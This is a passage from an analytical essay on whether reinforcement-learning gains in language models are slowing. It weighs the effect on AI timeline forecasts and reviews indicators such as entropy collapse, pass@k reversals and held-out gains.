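Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows an acceleration to match the fall in OpenAI's loss. In December, three METR researchers (Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich) offered a hypothesis to explain this, according to Techkoll. They suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes. In their account, the balance between lower loss and better token use has shifted over time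 at OpenAI. Both indexes let models use as many tokens as they need.

If the hypothesis is right, renewed gains from pretraining could hide a slowdown in RL. Suppose RL and longer thinking added 12 points to the frontier in one year and better base models added 2. The next year, RL and longer thinking added 7 and better base models added 7. The total is 14 points in both years, so the trend is straight even though the gain from RL and longer thinking fell by more than 40%. The steady ECI trend therefore doesn't show that the people who expected RL gains to slow were wrong.

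In 2025, a commenter on *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* proposed that RL compute was rapidly catching up with pretraining compute, and that if the resulting acceleration ended soon, it would have moved the long-term trend forward only once, by less than a year. That was a reasonable expectation if nothing else changed, but the faster pace has lasted about two years, which counts against this version of the forecast. Either RL kept producing gains for longer than the commenter allowed for, or better base models took over as the source of gains. The comparison of Fable 5 and 5.1 suggests that RL kept producing gains at Anthropic, while OpenAI's data suggests some of both.

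A better base model may also allow RL to produce gains again by making harder tasks usable for training. If a model solves a hard task on 0.1% of its attempts, a group of 64 attempts has a 6% chance of including a success, so the task is nearly useless for training. If a better base model raises the success rate to 1%, that chance rises to 47%, and the task becomes a good one to train on.

Small changes in loss could plausibly have effects this large. Between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.143 per token. For a typical stretch of 20 tokens of the test code, the probability of producing exactly that stretch rises by a factor of

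e<sup>20 × 0.143</sup> ≈ 17

The success rate would rise by much less than this, because a programming task has many correct solutions. But a modest improvement in predicting single tokens can still add up over a long task, which is consistent with the larger model's higher ceiling in the ScaleRL experiments.

This makes gains from RL and pretraining hard to separate, even in principle. If OpenAI ran the same RL on its 2025 and 2026 base models and the second improved by twice as many points, we could credit the extra points to either stage. Kaplan evidently thinks RL still has room to grow. According to 机器之心, he warns that if companies agreed to limit pretraining, they would turn to smaller base models with very intensive RL, which he considers more dangerous. He was arguing against a limit based on loss alone, so he had a reason to stress what RL can do, but his warning would make little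 sense if returns to RL were nearly exhausted.

How long better base models can keep capability gains going depends on why the models improved. If gw is right that OpenAI applied two years of research all at once, the loss won't keep falling by 0.156 a year once that backlog of research is used up. Extrapolating that rate would then be the same mistake as extrapolating the tenfold jump in RL compute from o1 to o3.

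## How much do AI timelines depend on RL scaling?

A timeline forecast estimates when AI will reach some milestone, such as doing all of a company's programming. A slowdown in RL gains, or in the compute behind them, would delay the milestone by roughly one to four years depending on the forecast, and by more for distant milestones. The newest forecasts are less sensitive to such a slowdown because their forecasters think AI systems are already speeding up AI research.

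### RL inside a trend line

Some forecasters put a growth rate for compute or algorithmic efficiency into a model, so they can lower that rate when they expect RL compute to catch up with pretraining. Others extend a trend line from past results. If that line covers the years in which developers scaled up RL, it includes the effect of RL even if the forecaster doesn't mention it.

Forecasters usually extrapolate METR's time horizon. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put its doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Anyone who extrapolates the 2025 rate assumes that whatever sped up progress will continue, and RL was presumably part of it. Greenblatt had thought that greatly scaled-up RL might produce an 8-hour horizon by August 2025, but progress was only about 50% faster than the historical rate, with no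 very large jumps.

Even so, the choice of years matters a lot. Daniel Kokotajlo tried both rates in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), keeping the rest of his settings fixed. With a plain exponential trend, AI fully automates coding in 2034. With the doubling time of about four months that he associates with the RL era, it does so in 2030. (He wasn't sure that he should keep the other settings fixed.)

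### What the AI Futures model does with compute

The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading developer would rather keep than its whole staff of programmers. The forecasters extend METR's time-horizon trend and guess how long a horizon such an AI would need, and from these they set the effective compute required. The model then simulates how quickly a developer gets there. Slower compute growth delays the date because training runs grow more slowly and researchers have fewer chips for the experiments that improve algorithms.

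The December 2025 version gave much later dates than the model behind AI 2027. With Eli Lifland's median settings, the superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes those five years to four changes:

| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding | About 2 years later |
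| New estimates for other settings, mostly the time horizon trend | About 1 year later |
| Slower growth in compute and research staff | About 1 year later |
| Progress depends on compute for experiments as well as on labour | About 1 year later |

Slower growth in compute therefore accounts for at most one of the five years, because that year also includes the effect of slower hiring. How much AI helps with its own development matters about twice as much.

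The model treats training compute as one quantity, so the catch-up point doesn't appear in it. Kokotajlo accounted for RL separately, when he adjusted the model's output by judgement. He thought RL scaling was the most plausible reason for faster progress since 2024. He expected "headwinds" once RL made up most of training compute, with growth falling back towards its long-run average from around the end of 2025. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, likewise expected progress to slow because training compute and staff would grow more slowly, before counting any help from AI.

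The next revision, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), went the other way. It cut the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The new doubling time is close to the RL-era pace, though a few months earlier Kokotajlo had given a good reason to expect that pace to end.

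Slower compute growth affects the late dates in the forecast more than the early ones. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it expects compute and staff to grow more slowly the further ahead it projects. If the Automated Coder doesn't arrive while compute is still growing quickly, it could take much longer.

### A forecast that depends only on compute

Whitfill and colleagues tied the time horizon to compute alone. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, so

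growth in horizon = *e* × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

with all growth rates measured on a logarithmic scale. The number *e* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Algorithms improve only as fast as compute for experiments allows. After an adjustment period, efficiency grows *k* times as fast as that compute. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of all research compute, then

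growth in horizon = *e* × (1 + *k*) × growth in research compute

The appendix gives rough values of 0.45 for *e* and 0.95 for *k*. With these values, if research compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon doubles about every 7 months, which matches METR's trend for 2019 to 2025. If compute only doubles each year, the horizon takes about 14 months to double.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The horizon at 50% reliability then reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029. The horizon at 80% reliability reaches one month seven years later than it would without the slowdown. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon starts shorter, so more of its growth comes after compute growth slows.

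They estimated *e* from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models in each family share a training recipe but used different amounts of compute. A single slope fitted 30 data points well, although gains seemed to level off a little for the largest models. If that levelling off is real, the delays would be much longer. For example, a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

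But the model counts only total research compute, so this delay is not the result of RL catching up with pretraining. The forecast also starts from the long-run pace, so it leaves out the faster pace of the RL era, which a forecaster might expect to end.

### One working month at two speeds

A simple extrapolation isolates the effect of losing that pace. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had a 50% horizon of 16 hours, according to a rough guess based on its ECI score. A working month is about 160 hours, so reaching a one-month horizon would take a tenfold increase, or 3.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, the horizon would reach one month in 13 months, in July 2027.

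Now suppose that RL had reached its catch-up point when Fable 5 came out, and that the doubling time rose to eight months. The same growth takes 27 months, and the date moves to September 2028. When the doubling time doubles like this,

delay = doublings still needed at the catch-up point × original doubling time

The table shows how the date changes with the starting horizon and the timing of the slowdown.

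| 50% horizon in June 2026 | Doubling time stays at 4 months | Rises to 8 months in December 2026 | Rises to 8 months in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | October 2027 | August 2028 | February 2029 |
| 16 hours | July 2027 | March 2028 | September 2028 |
| 27 hours | April 2027 | August 2027 | March 2028 |

Eight months is slightly pessimistic, since it is longer than the historical doubling time. If the doubling time returned to seven months in June 2026, the date in the middle row would be May 2028. The slowdown would probably also be gradual, which would shorten the delay.

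The same slowdown delays more distant milestones by more. Kokotajlo was unsure whether full coding automation needs an 80% horizon of one month or of 100 years. Suppose the 80% horizon in June 2026 was a fifth of the 50% horizon, or 3.2 hours. One working month is then 5.6 doublings away, and 100 working years is about 16. If the doubling time rises from four months to eight, the one-month milestone arrives almost two years later and the 100-year milestone more than five years later.

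The AI Futures Project, however, expects each doubling of the horizon to take less time than the last. Its forecasters reason that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon must at some point climb towards infinity. Under that assumption, a slowdown has less time to delay progress. Switching from this curve to a plain exponential made Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder five years later, so the assumed shape of the curve matters at least as much as anything he assumed about RL.

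### Ord's case for longer timelines

Ord argued in October 2025 that weaker compute scaling was a reason to expect slower AI progress. With pretraining stalled and cheap RL scaling nearly over, he saw longer answers as the main remaining way to turn more compute into better results. Longer answers cost more every time a model is used, so he expected that lengthening them further would stop being worth the money, first for most users and later for specialists.

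Ord said which way timelines should shift, but not by how many years. He also said compute is only one factor, since AI might improve itself or funding might collapse. The size of the effect depends on how much more scaling AI needs to reach the milestone. Ord expected little effect if a hundredfold increase in inference compute is enough, but he thought needing a thousandfold or millionfold increase would be a problem.

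The argument is reasonable, but one of its premises has weakened. Pretraining seems to have picked up again in 2026, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic, so RL and longer answers no longer have to provide all the gains.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project doubt that building a superhuman AI researcher requires better base models. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider what would happen if companies agreed not to train base models with lower loss. They find it plausible that post-training alone could "relatively efficiently" turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, one that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff. That AI could then probably build smarter systems despite the limit.

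They offer this as a possibility, without a calculation, and say it is unclear how far post-training can go without better base models. Half of Anthropic's million or so H100-equivalents, running RL for three months at 10% of peak speed, would perform about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That is roughly eight times the RL compute of a 2026 Claude model that split 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP evenly between pretraining and RL. Anthropic therefore has enough chips for most of one more tenfold increase on an existing base model, but a second would require more chips. If a superhuman researcher requires more than one tenfold increase, better methods have to make up the difference.

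### The November 2026 revision

The AI Futures Project's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), barely mentions RL. It was prompted by METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up. Lifland and colleagues take this estimate to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of that below 4%.

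All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish, had put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%. They reached the new date by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| The full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
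| Extrapolation of how much each ECI point adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much more productive staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

The February date deserves the least trust. The model put the probability of the observation below 4%, so some part of the model is probably wrong. Keeping only the few simulations that match the observation also selects the ones with the most extreme settings. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no strong conclusion. They also published quickly and warned that their work might contain mistakes.

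These figures could still include the effect of RL scaling, if nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's acceleration came partly from RL. If AI caused 40% of the acceleration rather than the 80% METR guessed, AI alone sped up progress about 1.4-fold rather than 1.7-fold. Much of the pace would then depend on RL compute, which can't keep growing as quickly, and the dates in the first three rows would be later. The last two rows don't use METR's estimate, but the final one relies on staff self-reports, which may be too optimistic.

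### How fast would progress be after that?

Takeoff is the period in which AI does the research that improves its successors. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. In the AI Futures model, takeoff can accelerate through better research taste alone, with no additional chips, if AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

With the model's median settings from December 2025, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 20% longer than the one before, but in 38% of simulations each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 13 years when each takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, and 19 months when each takes 0.7 times as long. In the slower case, progress depends heavily on new chips, so limits on compute matter much more.

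Slow progress now could also mean a faster takeoff later. Kokotajlo suspects that if the milestone arrives late, developers will have accumulated so many chips that the first automated researchers could improve extremely quickly.

Davidson describes a simpler test, which compares growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in the inputs to research:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

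Progress on a fixed stock of chips keeps accelerating if *r* is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1. Algorithms that work better at larger scale can make *r* look too high. In Davidson's invented example, correcting for this lowers *r* by about a quarter. An estimate of 2 would stay well above 1, but an estimate of 1.3 would drop to about 1.0.

### More chips or better ideas?

AI researchers could produce a huge number of ideas, but they can't produce chips nearly as quickly. If the next gains from RL mainly require more rollouts, even perfect researchers will have to wait for data centres. If the gains require better loss functions, tasks or ways to assign credit within a long attempt, slower growth in RL compute might barely delay the milestones.

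The ScaleRL experiments support the second possibility, since just correcting a rounding problem raised the ceiling. Anthropic has enough chips to repeat the whole study in about an hour. A large staff of AI researchers could therefore run several studies like it a day, and would probably find improvements that people have missed.

But if an improvement appears only in large runs, the researchers have to test it in large runs. Even if Anthropic did nothing else, it could do only about 30 RL runs a year at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP each. Kokotajlo's route to automated research also includes "massively scaled-up" versions of current systems, trained on far more varied environments and much longer tasks. That would take a lot of RL compute as well as good ideas.

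Research labour has no effect in Whitfill and colleagues' main model, but it does in a version in their appendix. In that version, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45%, rather than the main model's 50%, if research staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. AI could make the effective research staff grow much faster than that. But with the appendix's values, the effective staff would have to grow almost sevenfold a year to prevent any slowdown if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year.

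METR's guess about Anthropic implies that, after roughly a year, AI was worth as much as having about 2.7 times the research staff. If the human staff also grew 1.6-fold, the effective staff grew about 4.3-fold. At that rate, halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by only about 13%. This assumes that AI's contribution keeps growing as fast every year and that labour can substitute for experiments this easily, but nobody has shown either.

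Even forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion soon, in which AI research rapidly accelerates, think compute would affect its date. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies limit the share of their compute they use to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the explosion by a year. In their example, a company now uses 64% of its compute for this work, so the cap would cut that compute by a factor of 4.3. If compute grows fourfold a year, the cut removes about a year's growth, which is very close to the delay they estimate.

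## What would show that RL scaling is running out?

The clearest sign would be shrinking gains from each tenfold increase in RL compute on tasks outside the training set, even after the developer has tried harder tasks, a better training recipe and a stronger base model. Only the developer can run that check. Outsiders have to rely on small open models, the scores of released models, and what companies announce and buy. All of this evidence can look like saturation when the cause is something else.

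### Gains on held-out tasks

Developers can measure this as in the ScaleRL experiments, by testing saved copies of the model on tasks kept out of training. Scores on the training tasks are a poor substitute. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems 20 times, using RLVR, which is RL on tasks whose answers a program can check. After the fifth pass, the success rate on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, while the score on separate problems stayed at about 72%.

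A flat held-out score would be a warning that RL scaling is running out, but this one probably went flat because the training problems had become too easy. Over the whole run, the share of them that the model solved on at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%, so it had little left to learn from most of the set. A fault in the training recipe, like the rounding problem in the ScaleRL experiments, can also flatten the curve. A developer can test whether the problems are the cause by continuing training from the same saved copy of the model on new, harder ones. If the score starts rising again, the old problems were the limit, and RL can still improve the model.

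Outsiders rarely see such curves. The one that Meta published for Muse Spark rose smoothly, but against training steps rather than compute.

### Loss of variety

RL works by comparing different attempts at a task, so it stalls if the attempts are all alike. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability across possible next tokens. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens split it evenly. Developers average it over the tokens in a batch of attempts.

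Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, ran RL on 11 base models and did nothing to keep entropy up. It fell towards zero, and scores levelled off as it fell. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in score came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. A simple formula fitted the relation:

*R* = *b* − *a* × e<sup>*H*</sup>

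*R* is the score on test problems, *H* is the entropy, and *a* and *b* depend on the model and the training data. At zero entropy the score reaches its ceiling, *b* − *a*. If *a* is 20 points and *b* is 70, the model scores 34 at an entropy of 0.6 and 48 at 0.1. Its ceiling is 50, so a developer who sees an entropy of 0.1 can expect only about two more points. For one family of models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted the scores over the next 200 with a typical error of about one point.

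The ceiling is not fixed, though. Entropy falls because updates raise the probability of tokens that are already likely and lead to success. Rewarding a rare token raises entropy. Cui and colleagues therefore limited updates on the tokens that lower entropy most. According to *Recipe*, the method's documentation in the RL software package verl, the method beat GRPO by an average of 2.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% with a 32-billion-parameter one.

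Another common fix, called Clip-Higher, loosens the limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) found that it prevents entropy collapse but not a later stall, so a run can stop improving with plenty of entropy left. The paper also warned that entropy can climb so high that noise obscures the learning signal.

Low entropy doesn't prove saturation. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces changes in entropy to the limits on updates, rollouts from older versions of the model, and the variety of the training data. According to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy* (2025), the usual limits on updates push entropy down even when rewards are random and there is nothing to learn. Cui and colleagues don't claim their formula is universal, since other researchers saw different patterns with other models and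 data.

Entropy is easy to record, but frontier developers don't publish their entropy logs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from RL runs, reports that recording it takes two lines of code and describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. If the formula held for that agent, it had used up about two-thirds of its possible gain by then.

### One attempt against many

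Pass@1 can rise while pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in *k* attempts, stalls or falls. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt, but fewer when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its RL version at 128 attempts. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

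Lower entropy explained only part of the RL model's shortfall at large *k*. When Yue and colleagues made its output as random as the base model's, it still did worse than the base model there. They concluded that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones.

If that is right, the base model limits what RL can achieve, and the gap between pass@1 and the base model's pass@256 is roughly the room left. That gap exceeded 40 points for all six RL algorithms they tested. (Some of those points are lucky guesses, which add up over 256 attempts.)

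Pass@1 can also stall long before it closes the gap with pass@256. In Chen and colleagues' run, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth training passes, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Pass@1 was still more than 30 points below pass@256, so the base model's limit can't have caused the stall.

Chen and colleagues also dispute what a falling pass@256 means. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, then

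pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If a model has a *p* = 1/8 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it is practically certain to succeed within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can narrow the range of the model's answers and make it lose rare solutions to other problems. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Even ordinary training let the model solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, though it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved.

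*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. At a 1% success rate, all eight attempts in a group fail 92% of the time, so the model can settle on a wrong answer before it samples a right one.

Other work has found that RL can extend what a model can solve. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL, a 2025 study in which prolonged RL let a model solve some problems that its base version had failed despite extensive sampling. Cheng and colleagues found that after RL on mathematics, Qwen's pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeds, but fell on AIME 2024. The trained model used fewer distinct strategies per question, yet 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base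 model couldn't produce those strategies.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) argues that most reported reversals are not statistically established at typical sample sizes, and that limits on answer length distort the comparison by cutting off one model's answers more often than the other's. On 1,060 new competition problems with a 32,000-token limit, the reversal held for two 1.5-billion-parameter models but not for two 7-billion-parameter models.

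Given these results, a falling pass@k is better evidence that training was badly targeted than that RL is exhausted. Anyone can check for such a fall on open models released with their base models. The rise in Muse Spark's pass@16 is little reassurance about the frontier, because the two confirmed reversals happened somewhere between about 11 and 63 attempts, so a test with 16 attempts could easily miss one.

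### Successive models on one base

If RL scaling is running out, later models on the same base should gain less per unit of added RL compute. Outsiders usually know neither the compute nor the base, so they use points gained per release instead, which can mislead. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.4 scored 3.2 ECI points above GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.5 scored only 2.2 points above GPT-5.4. But the first gain took twelve weeks and the second seven, so the yearly rate rose from about 14 points to 16, before falling to about 11 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The 90% intervals on these scores are three to six points wide, so none of these differences means much.

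DeepSeek's releases show how a forecaster could conclude too early that RL scaling is running out. R1, built on V3's base model, scored 6.6 points above V3, and the May 2025 update of R1 added only 2.3. V3.2 added another 4.5 by December, though the index doesn't record how much DeepSeek had changed the base model by then. Comparing models with nearly equal pretraining loss is safer, and Claude Fable 5.1's gain over Fable 5 shows no sign of exhaustion.

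### Gains at equal length

A model's headline score can keep rising after RL has stopped improving its reasoning, because RL can also teach it to write longer answers. Its score at a fixed answer length would not rise in that case.

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released RL models with the models they started from, all of which already reasoned at length. Yang split each gain into finishing (answering before the token limit), reliability (being right once finished) and reach (solving problems that the starting model answered eight times and always got wrong). With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing made up 82% of the changes. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models caught up on many of the problems where they had trailed.

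For the 16 models whose starting model already had enough tokens, reliability on physics problems rose by about 3 points on average, so RL did improve more than length. Reach never rose by more than 2.1 points, which supports Yue and colleagues, although eight failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem.

The choice of length limit can also produce a misleading result. After RL taught it to write longer answers, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B finished only 65% of them within 2,000 tokens, compared with 98% for its starting model. Testers should therefore include a limit at which both models nearly always finish. With closed models, outsiders can often cap the answer length but can't test the base model.

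### Gains confined to trained fields

If scores rose only in fields with their own training tasks, that would suggest RL had stopped improving general ability. Yang's results are weak evidence against this. All 20 models were trained on competition mathematics, yet reliability on physics rose in all of those 16, although physics made up at most about 1% of the training data for models whose developers published the mix. However, physics is close to mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress on tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have sped up as much as progress on its headline measures.

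Gains in only a few fields could also occur just because developers are buying training tasks for the products that sell best. Outsiders can see the scores in each field, but not which fields a developer trained on.

### Spending and announcements

A developer that saw RL gains fade would probably move compute back to pretraining. The falling losses at OpenAI and Anthropic are consistent with fading RL gains, but also with continuing gains, because a better base model makes more tasks usable for RL. Neither company publishes how it divides its compute.

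Prices of training environments are just as hard to interpret. A fall could mean that developers want fewer tasks, or that models have made tasks cheaper to build. An environment stops being useful once a model masters it, so a short useful life can mean that the model is learning fast. A long one can mean either that the tasks are harder or that the model has stopped improving. Interviews have provided prices for one point in time, but data on how long environments stay useful are private.

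Fewer claims of RL scale-ups would be even weaker evidence. xAI advertised its tenfold increase in 2025, but a company whose RL is working has good reason not to reveal how. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's assessment. According to Globaia's summary of that assessment, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. This is only mildly reassuring, because METR's view of the bottlenecks had changed several times.

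### Saturated benchmarks

Scores on a benchmark can level off long before RL stops improving models. Suppose, as Ord estimated, that ten times more RL doubles the odds of a right answer. A model that scores 50% then rises to 67%, but one that scores 97% rises only to 98.5%. If 2% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 98%. AIME 2025, on which Microsoft scored 97.0%, is therefore almost useless for judging the next tenfold increase in RL. Very hard tests have the same problem, because doubling the odds moves a score of 1% only to about 2%.

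Measuring progress in doublings of the odds shows how much room a test has left. In April 2026, Muse Spark, in a mode that runs several agents in parallel, scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and 38% on FrontierScience Research. It would have needed almost four more doublings on the exam and five on the science test to reach 95%. Muse Spark was well behind the best models, so Humanity's Last Exam may have little room left by December, which makes FrontierScience Research the safer choice. Unsolved research problems are harder still, but they differ too much from one another to give a steady gain per tenfold increase.

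Switching to harder tests makes it more difficult to compare new models with old ones. Epoch AI found that few benchmarks cover a wide enough range of models to reveal a change of pace, and models from 2024 would have scored near zero on a test hard enough for today's models.

### Readings at the end of 2026

| Indicator | Current reading | Public data on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out gain per tenfold increase in RL compute | Muse Spark rose smoothly in April, plotted against steps | **None** per unit of compute |
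| Entropy | Collapses in small runs without a fix | **None** |
| Pass@k at large *k* | Mixed on small open models | **None** |
| Gains between models on one base | Fable 5.1 gained 4.7 AECI points on Fable 5 in about two months | Partial |
| Gains at equal length | About 3 points of reliability on physics in open models | Partial, without base models |
| Gains outside trained fields | Mixed | Partial, without training mixes |
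| Compute moving back to pretraining | Pretraining has picked up at OpenAI and Anthropic | **None** on the split |
| Environment prices and useful life | Mostly $200 to $2,000 per task | Partial on prices, **none** on useful life |
| Claims of RL scale-ups | Still appearing, as with Grok 4.7's longer RL run | Yes |
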